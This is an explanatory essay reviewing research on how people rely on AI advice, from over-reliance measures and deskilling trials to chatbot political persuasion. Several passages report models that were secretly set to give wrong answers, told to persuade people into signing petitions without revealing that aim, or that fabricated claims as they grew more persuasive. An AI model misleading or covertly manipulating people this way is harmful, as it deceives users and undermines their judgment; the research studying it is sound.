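If someone first guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, is advised that it holds 600 and settles on 550, they have moved 150 of the possible 200, so the weight is 0.75. The weight is negative if a person moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. It is undefined if the advice matches the first guess, and erratic if the two are close. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) give the example of someone who moved from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69. They excluded such extreme values from their analysis of weights.

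In one study, participants estimated the contents of two jars before and after seeing GPT-4o's advice. About 80% of the final answers moved at least slightly towards the advice, 61% moved more than halfway, and 33% moved nearly all the way. The share of answers that "relied" on the model could therefore be a third or four fifths, depending on how far an answer has to move to count as reliance.

For choices between fixed options, researchers can count how often people end up with the model's answer when their own first answer was different.

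Researchers usually judge whether people rely on advice too much by counting how often they follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance). These counts can be inaccurate. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, defines the over-reliance rate as the share of cases in which people were wrong when the AI was wrong. Among people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, the rate was 66% for tutors and 76% for online participants. But a control group that saw no suggestions also had an over-reliance rate, though a lower one. Those people can't have relied on the AI, so part of every group's rate must be ordinary mistakes.

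### Good bets that lose

Suppose a user answers 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 85% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 51, only the model is right on 34, only the user is right on 9, and both are wrong on 6. A user who always follows the model gets 85 right but misses 9 that they would have answered correctly alone.

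Under the usual definition, those 9 cases are over-reliance. But if the user can't tell them apart from the 34 cases where the model is right and the user is wrong, always following the model is the best policy. A user who instead kept their own answer in a random half of the disagreements would get only about 73 right. A user who could always tell which of two conflicting answers was right would get 94.

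Most people are somewhere in between. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions are on a subject the user knows well, and the user gets 95% of those right but only about 51% of the rest. The user would then do best to keep their own answers in that subject and follow the model elsewhere.

| What the user can tell | How often the best policy follows the model in a disagreement | Right answers given up | Total right out of 100 |
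|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 9 | 85 |
| Which 20 questions are in their subject | 91% | 6 | 87 |
| Which answer is right | 79% | 0 | 94 |

None of these users relies too much, although two of them regularly replace right answers with wrong ones. The right amount of reliance depends on what the user can tell about each case. Following the model at the right rate isn't enough. A user who follows it in 79% of disagreements but picks those cases at random gets only 80 right, fewer than by always following it.

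Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They compare a person's actual score, B, with three scores that an ideally rational decision-maker could reach by choosing between the person's first answer and the AI's:

- R₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and never following it.
- R, the benchmark, is the best score possible when the decision-maker uses all the available information about each case.
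- Rₘ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did.

Over-reliance means following the AI more often than the decision-maker who scores R would. The person's shortfall then has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the benchmark is 94, the user who follows the AI at random in 79% of disagreements has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of (94 − 80) / (94 − 85), or about 1.6. A total loss above 1 means the person would have done better by using the same source every time.

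Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it too often, but this hurt their performance only a little, and far less than following it on the wrong questions did. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that nearly every group would have done better by always following it.

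For their main benchmark, Guo and colleagues come close to assuming that an ideal user could always tell which answer was right, as in the last row of the table. Real users can't, so some of what the method counts as discrimination loss may be unavoidable. Guo and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate of the benchmark.

### What people do with wrong advice

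The best-known recent experiments on over-reliance secretly control whether the model is right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,372 people in total. Participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

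In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who had faced more wrong answers.

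Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a model's output with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates the effect, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people were already inclined to give. Access to the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on the puzzles it got wrong. People consulted it on 53% of those puzzles, so if access made no difference on the rest, consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points. That is a large effect, but it also means that many of the people who "followed" a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway.

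It is also unclear how carefully people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but someone can think hard about a bad explanation and still find it convincing. They acknowledge that surrender isn't inherently irrational. With the two kinds of puzzle weighted equally, people with access to the chatbot solved about 51%, slightly more than people without access and slightly more than they would have solved by always copying a chatbot that was right half the time.

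People can also answer a hard question by saying they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all the questions wrong.

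In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong in a later experiment where the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. Across the experiments without rewards for accuracy, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average, and people without it at 30.

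That experiment also included groups who gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore paid only if the chance of being right was above 50%. People without AI were right on 33% of questions, declined 21%, and lost an average of about one cent per question. People with AI were right on 17%, declined 2%, and lost about six cents per question. Both groups answered too often, but the group with AI did so much more.

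Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. People who look something up in an encyclopedia also stop saying "I don't know", and few people object. Whether the participants trusted the model too much depends on how often models get such questions right, and newer ones do better. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments show that people readily trust an answer they can't check, but not how much trust would have been reasonable.

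### Telling good advisers from bad

A stronger test is whether people adjust their reliance once an adviser has a track record. Jones and colleagues examined this in four experiments, using the design described earlier. Each participant had five conversations with the model. In the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time, or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

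The model's task was hardest in the third experiment. On the fifth question, it had to talk each participant out of the correct answer they had given with the most confidence, 95% on average. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| | Model right in all four earlier conversations | Model wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
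| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad adviser only when they received feedback. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The second experiment also gave no feedback, and its fifth question was one that the participant had felt unsure about. The model changed people's minds 90% of the time after a perfect record and 89% of the time after four wrong answers.

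In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right, but only 48% when it was wrong. So participants could often sense a bad argument even without feedback, but this didn't make them more suspicious of the model the next time.

The 67% figure is the highest in the table, but it is poor evidence of over-reliance. Those participants had just seen the model get all four questions right, and had learned that two of their own four answers were wrong, though they had been fairly confident in them. Deferring to the model on the fifth question was sensible, even though the model was wrong. A good track record makes an adviser's rare errors more persuasive, and feedback can't prevent this.

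Better evidence comes from the first experiment, where participants got feedback and felt unsure about the fifth question. On that question, 61% of them switched to the model's answer even though it had been wrong on all four earlier questions. Each question had only two options, so advice that is always wrong is as useful as advice that is always right, provided people do the opposite. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The other 21 or so percentage points are hard to justify by anything the participants knew, although the group had only 37 people.

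People seem to trust models before seeing how well they perform. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was sometimes another participant instead of GPT-5. People accepted the model's position 83% of the time and the human's 65%. The model was already more persuasive in the first conversation, before either had a track record. Its messages were about four times as long as the human's, which may have helped.

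### What if the model is usually right?

In all three series, the researchers made the models fail far more often than people would normally expect. Critics can fairly object that this says little about the harm done by models that are usually right. Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough calculation. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right a share a of the time, their accuracy would be

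31.5% + a × (71.0% − 31.5%)

People would solve more puzzles with the chatbot than the 45.8% they managed alone whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 85% of the time, they would solve about 65%, even though they would still accept most of the wrong answers they asked for. They could get 85% by copying every answer, and they would fall far short of that mainly because they consulted the chatbot on only about half the puzzles, so by this measure their bigger mistake would be relying on it too little.

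Research with models that researchers had not rigged supports the same conclusion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions and decide what care to seek. Participants did worse than the models alone and no better than people who used their ordinary resources. They had access to good advice but lost much of its value in their conversations with the models.

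People can also think highly of advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports that participants in the charity experiment from the last section rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but that its advice didn't change how much they gave. So ratings of trust are a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

The objection is strong against any claim that people with access to AI are worse off on average. It is weaker against the finding that people are bad at noticing when a model is wrong, since greater accuracy doesn't make a model's remaining errors easier to spot. They may become harder to spot if they occur only on questions too difficult for the user to check. High average accuracy is also little protection when a single error can do serious harm, as with a drug dose. Marcoccia and colleagues say that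 nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree. Researchers running such an experiment should tell some participants how accurate the model is, so that they can compare how those participants behave with what those participants had reason to believe.

### Feedback and stakes

A good remedy would make people reject more wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. Feedback combined with rewards did this in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Participants in one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%). But they still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when it was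 right.

Shaw and Nave didn't test rewards and feedback separately. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, money alone had a modest effect. In the experiment that measured confidence, it reduced the number of times people asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%. It hardly increased how often people answered "I don't know", though reminders of the payments before every question worked somewhat better in the next experiment. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, these experiments can't show whether money also makes people reject good advice.

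Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback is the more powerful of the two, but it is often unavailable. People mostly ask models about things they don't know. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application could have many causes besides a bad cover letter. Questions about history or relationships may never have a clear answer. Users can get some feedback by asking a model questions in the same field that they can already answer. But a model that does well on those may still fail on harder ones, and its earlier success would make users more likely to believe its wrong answers.

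### Answering first

Another common suggestion is that people decide for themselves before they see the model's answer, which at least gives them something to compare it with. But everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments did this, and many still abandoned right answers they had been almost certain of.

An experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again tested this more directly. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed this experiment, and their results cast some doubt on how similar the two groups were.

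Answering first also takes time and effort, which people often hope to save by asking a model. Bo and colleagues point out that answering first already forces people to think. Their experiment had everyone answer first, so its results may understate how much people rely on a model when they go straight to its answer.

### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

Bo and colleagues asked 400 people to answer two difficult LSAT questions and estimate the contents of jars, with advice from a language model that was right half the time. They tested three changes to how the advice looked. One added a reminder to verify the information. Another highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The third removed the final answer and left only the reasoning, so people had to work out the recommendation themselves.

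The first two columns of figures below show what people did on the LSAT questions when their first answer differed from the model's. The last two show what share of those decisions would be right if the model were right in 50% or 80% of such disagreements.

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions, model right in 50% | Right decisions, model right in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
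| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Answer removed | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and removing the answer both made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seem to have made people reject more right advice. Whether they help overall depends on how often the model is right. They help with a model that is right half the time, but with one that is right in 80% of disagreements, people would be better off with the plain advice. This calculation is rough, because the drops in following right advice were not statistically significant and people might treat a better model differently.

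Of the changes in the table, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two errors, but it didn't do so on the jar task. People may also learn to ignore a message they see every day. Blanchard and colleagues report that in another study, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no significant effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. They consider general warnings the weakest of the common remedies.

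Removing the answer had the clearest drawbacks. On the jar task, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first attempt. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, perhaps because the calculation seemed like too much trouble. All three changes made people rate the advice as less helpful, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to adopt them.

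The highlighting may have failed partly because it marked low-probability words. A word can have a low probability because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence, rather than because the claim is uncertain. Stating uncertainty about the claim itself should be more useful. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends training models to do this, and warns that empathy and pleasantries can make a system seem more competent than it is.

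### Making answers easier to check

Explanations meant to help people judge a model's answer can lead them to rely on it too much. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance, and others in which they may have increased it by making people trust the model more. Blanchard and colleagues similarly found that explanations can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it.

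The effort of checking also explains some of the results in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), where people saw an AI's two best answers to each question. The suggestions helped when they made checking easier, for example by narrowing a long text down to one specific thing to look for, but not when checking them took more effort than people had put into their own answer. On some of the hardest questions, the right answer was often the second suggestion, and people may have fixed on the first instead of comparing the two openly.

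People can also check more selectively if they know where a system tends to go wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. This kind of knowledge raised the user's score from 85 to 87 in the earlier example. But someone has to find out where each model fails and update the description when a new version comes out.

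## Can depending on a reliable model still be a problem?

Suppose a model were right so often that following it was nearly always the best policy. People who followed it would not be relying on it too much by the measures in the last section. They would still depend on it epistemically, because they would hold beliefs whose grounds they couldn't check. People have long asked whether this kind of dependence on experts is a problem.

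### Trust as a reason to believe

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that depending on experts is normal and usually rational. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he did not have the evidence for either and doubted he could ever follow the mathematics of relativity. In such cases, laypeople have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons. This reason concerns the expert rather than cancer or relativity, but Hardwig still counts it as a good reason for belief. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational.

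Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the report. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the group has the knowledge and no individual member does.

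Hardwig thinks laypeople can refuse to defer to an expert mainly when they have reason to think the expert is biased, dishonest or protecting colleagues. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks they can also judge between experts who disagree. They can compare how well each expert answers the other's arguments, find out which side other experts take, and look at credentials, conflicts of interest and track records. Track records may be the most useful, because claims that only experts can assess often become easy to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

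Agreement among experts can be worth less than it seems. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds support only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. For a yes-or-no question where both answers seemed equally likely beforehand,

odds that two agreeing experts are right = P(first right) / P(first wrong) × P(second agrees, if first right) / P(second agrees, if first wrong)

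Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time. The first expert's answer alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that it is correct. If the two experts make errors independently, the second's agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1. If the second agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when the first is wrong, the second is still right 80% of the time overall, but agreement raises the odds only to 6 to 1. If the second is a disciple who repeats whatever the first claims, agreement leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

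Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle doesn't always hold. A possible exception is a disciple who had good reasons for choosing their expert, since the choice is then some evidence of the expert's quality.

### A different kind of expert

A doctor who gives bad advice can lose patients, a reputation or a licence, and a language model can't. But personal stakes also distort advice. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model has no career to protect, though its developer has commercial interests that users may find hard to see. More importantly, nobody vouches for a particular reply. An encyclopedia has no stake in its articles either, but an author or editor read them before publication. A search engine leads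 to pages that somebody chose to publish, whereas the first person to read a chatbot's reply is usually the user.

Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy even in people. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Still, an honest expert will often hesitate over a difficult case or refer it to someone else. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes how models can fabricate answers near the limits of their knowledge without qualification, such as by citing a law that doesn't exist. Most tests score only whether the answer is right, which gives developers little reason to train models to withhold answers. An encyclopedia has no entry for a topic it doesn't cover, but a model may answer as fluently as when it is right.

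People also use one model for every subject. They wouldn't normally trust an accountant's medical advice because last year's tax return was correct, but they can easily carry trust in a chatbot from one subject to another. Encyclopedias also cover every subject, but different people write the articles, so a weak article on tax needn't mean a weak one on medicine. In one respect, a model is easier to test than a human expert. According to *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), models' judgments can change with seemingly irrelevant details of the context, so a user can ask the same question several times with such details altered and treat a change in the answer as a warning. An answer that stays the same could still be wrong.

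A second opinion from another model is worth less than one from an independent expert, because models' errors are correlated. For most everyday questions, people can still check a model against professionals and reference works, but this becomes harder when the professionals use models too. A second doctor who has asked the same chatbot is partly like Goldman's disciple, who believes whatever his guru says, so the doctor's agreement adds less evidence than an independent opinion would.

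Fluency is probably the most serious of these differences, because the others would matter much less to someone who could tell which answers were doubtful. Recognizing doubtful answers takes some understanding of the subject.

### Answers and understanding

Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a model's reliability is part of the danger, because the more reliable its answers are, the less reason people have to work out why they are true. Hila grants that models can pass on reliable information, but says that a person who merely accepts it lacks the reflective grasp of reasons that full knowledge requires.

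There is a strong case for treating understanding differently from true belief, because a person can accept an answer on trust but has to grasp the reasons for themselves. Hardwig imagines hearing from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, and believing it without any idea of what a quark is. His belief would be true and well supported, but he could do almost nothing with it except repeat it. Similarly, someone who follows spoken directions through a town may arrive as reliably as a local, but is less likely to find another way if a road is closed.

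One reply is that people have always specialised. None of the 99 physicists understood the whole experiment, and this did not harm physics. Hila partly agrees, arguing that the duty to understand applies only within a person's own field, and that elsewhere it is enough to assess whether a source is reliable. The disagreement is therefore mostly about people who rely on a model in a subject they are supposed to master, such as students, programmers and doctors.

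Specialisation also works only if somebody has the evidence. Hardwig points out that a chain of people who trust one another must end with someone who did the inquiry. If everyone in a field leaves the same part of it to a model, there may be no such person, and the field's shared knowledge could decline as in the collapse model described earlier. Whether this happens is an empirical question, because a model can also explain its answers and so could leave people understanding more than they would have without it.

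### Faster work, less learning

The largest study of this kind, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to read a plot and move its parts on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% for high school students and 9.0% for middle school students, and fifth-graders' times showed no detectable change.

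To find out whether students also learned less, the researchers analyzed only the randomly assigned questions on a test that colleges use to place students in mathematics courses. In supervised tests (6,698 answers), the odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters, which would lower a 70% chance of solving one to about 64%. In unsupervised tests (3,223 answers), the odds rose by 85%, presumably because many students were using AI during the test.

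A change in the curriculum or the students could hardly explain why results got worse under supervision and better without it. But the 25% fall is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 44%. The learning times and test results also come from different groups of students, so the study can't show that the students who saved time were the ones who later failed. Nobody observed whether any of the students used AI. Four of the study's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

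Randomised trials give better evidence about causes, but on a smaller scale. In four of them, participants practised or studied something, and all of them then took a test without AI. Adults practised fractions in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), programmers learned an unfamiliar code library in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), and students studied a technical topic and wrote an essay about it in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The fourth trial, by Bastani and colleagues, was in high-school mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews these four and other trials.

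| Trial | Participants | AI group | Comparison group | AI group's unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 US adults | GPT-5, with the solutions loaded in advance | No AI | Solved 71% of problems, compared with 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 mostly junior programmers | A chatbot | Web search and documentation | 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz |
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 high-school students | GPT-4 | No AI | Exam scores 17% lower |
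| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Any AI tool, plus ordinary resources | Ordinary resources | 7.2 percentage points higher at once, 3.9 higher a week later |

(Liu and colleagues' first experiment found a larger gap, 57% compared with 74%, but its rules probably removed more weak participants from the comparison group than from the AI group.)

Time may explain part of the conflict. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone up to 35 minutes, and both groups spent about equally long on the task, though those with AI spent slightly less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Students on ALEKS, by contrast, could stop as soon as they had an answer. A chatbot may therefore help people learn more per minute but also lead them to spend less time learning.

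What people ask for also seems to matter. In Liu and colleagues' AI group, the 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people without AI. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains faded among students who had AI write for them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin's participants scored 65% or more if they used AI for conceptual questions, but below 40% if they had it write the code.

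But people chose how to use the AI, so these gaps may partly reflect how much they wanted to learn. In Liu and colleagues' AI group, the few people who reported not using the AI did best of all, at 89%. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly giving some students a version of GPT-4 that offered hints instead of solutions. Those students did not do detectably worse on the exam than students without AI. As Fan notes, this suggests, but doesn't establish, that an assistant's design can prevent the harm.

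In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers also need this skill to check code that a model has written, so people who learn a subject by collecting a model's answers may become worse at judging those answers than people who learn it in other ways.

### Losing a skill

These trials mostly show that people failed to gain a skill, which is different from losing one. The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. These systems aren't language models, but they raise the same question of what happens to a skill when a machine does part of the work.

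*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it (795) and the three months after (648). Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

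In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill when doctors in a Norwegian trial stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
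| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it, but this is weak evidence against the Polish finding. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a true rate after AI of about 23% to 31%, so their rate could have fallen nearly as much as the rate in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it very little.

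The timing also differed, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would be reassuring for doctors who stop using AI permanently, but not for patients whose doctor has it only on some days.

### Stuck in one's own code

Students' accounts suggest that relying on AI can lead people to rely on it more. For *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 software engineering students three times and held four focus groups. The students had spent a semester designing and building a web application in teams, in a course that encouraged them to use AI. Some let it make design decisions, then got stuck in code that they had produced but could not understand, and had to rely on AI even more to continue. They described feeling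 ashamed, frustrated and detached from their work.

The study has no comparison group, and students facing unfamiliar technology and tight deadlines got lost in their own code long before chatbots existed, so AI may not have caused the problem. Some students regained control by having AI work in small steps they could test, editing its plans before it wrote code, and asking it to explain the result. These methods required some knowledge of the technology, which some students had to learn first. Looser deadlines and instruction in working with AI also helped.

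Using a model can also make people less likely to look for help elsewhere. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, AI had replaced search engines, forums and documentation as the first place to look. In 12 of the 13 accounts, developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something. This saves everyone time, but gives senior colleagues fewer chances to notice what a junior developer has misunderstood.

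### When dependence is fragile

Most people couldn't manage without a pharmacist and wouldn't notice if one made a subtle mistake. This is tolerable because other professionals can catch the mistake and people can switch pharmacies. Dependence on a model becomes fragile when users can no longer notice its errors, switch to another source or do without it.

These abilities protect against different failures. If a company raises its prices or its service breaks down, users who can switch will be fine. But if a model's answers get worse without warning, only users who notice will have a reason to switch. A different model may also make many of the same mistakes, in which case users need a human expert or enough skill of their own.

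People can easily lose the ability to notice a model's errors because losing it makes little difference while the model works well. Suppose a model gets 95 tasks out of 100 right, and a user finds and fixes 60% of its errors. That user ends up with 98 correct results, while a user who can't find any errors has 95. If the model then gets only 80 right, perhaps because the tasks have changed, the first user ends up with 92 correct results and the second with 80, so the gap between them grows from 3 tasks to 12.

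How well people do with a model is therefore a poor guide to how well they would do without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people did better with AI than they did once it was taken away. People would have to work without the model from time to time to find out whether they could still cope. Someone who uses a chatbot to translate a menu needn't bother, but a doctor or programmer whose job includes catching the model's mistakes has good reason to.

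## Do models push users' conclusions in a particular direction?

People who can't tell when a model is wrong probably can't tell when its answers favor one side either. Researchers have tested whether models shift people's conclusions in a particular direction, using chatbots instructed to persuade, writing assistants with a hidden slant, and ordinary assistants with neither. The evidence of a shift is by far the weakest for ordinary assistants, which are the kind most people use.

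### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 models for about nine minutes. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and balanced the 707 issues politically. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

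On average, the chatbots moved people 9.4 points towards the side they argued for, compared with the control group. People who initially disagreed with that side moved 15.2 points. If everyone heard the same side, opinions would shift and probably become more alike, because those furthest from the chatbot's position would move the most. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Lin and colleagues found smaller effects in a study of the 2024 US presidential election. They asked 2,306 US citizens how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then had them talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100, of which about a third remained after a month. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot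 measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was at least 10 points. The difference is probably because most Americans had firm views about Trump by 2024, while far fewer had thought much about psychedelics.

Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) removed this warning and studied behaviour as well as opinions. The experiment instructed models to get people to sign real UK petitions without revealing that aim. The control group talked with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling, to account for any effect of simply talking to a chatbot.

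### Persuasive facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the instructions they gave models to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the user's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model information about the user added only 0.4 points, although many people fear this would make AI persuasion far more powerful.

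The most persuasive conversations were also less accurate. The table compares the average conversation with Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

| | Average | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift in opinion, people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
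| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

By these figures, the most persuasive combination gave people about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with averages of 4.7 and 0.9. That is over three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They conclude that inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

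Routine updates can also change how persuasive a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, while the August 2024 version shifted them by 8.6. The two versions were about the same size and differed mainly in their later training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds about 1.6 points. The March 2025 version also made many more inaccurate claims than the earlier one.

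In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. This was true in the US, Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai suggest that imbalances in what the models "know" may be responsible, since the chatbots were instructed to stick to the facts.

### Chatbots beside human persuaders

These effects look large compared with hearing no argument, but people outside experiments hear arguments from many sources. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, reading a 200-word message written by a model shifted opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation shifted them by about 10. So most of the effect came from being given a decent argument for one side, and conversation added about 3 points.

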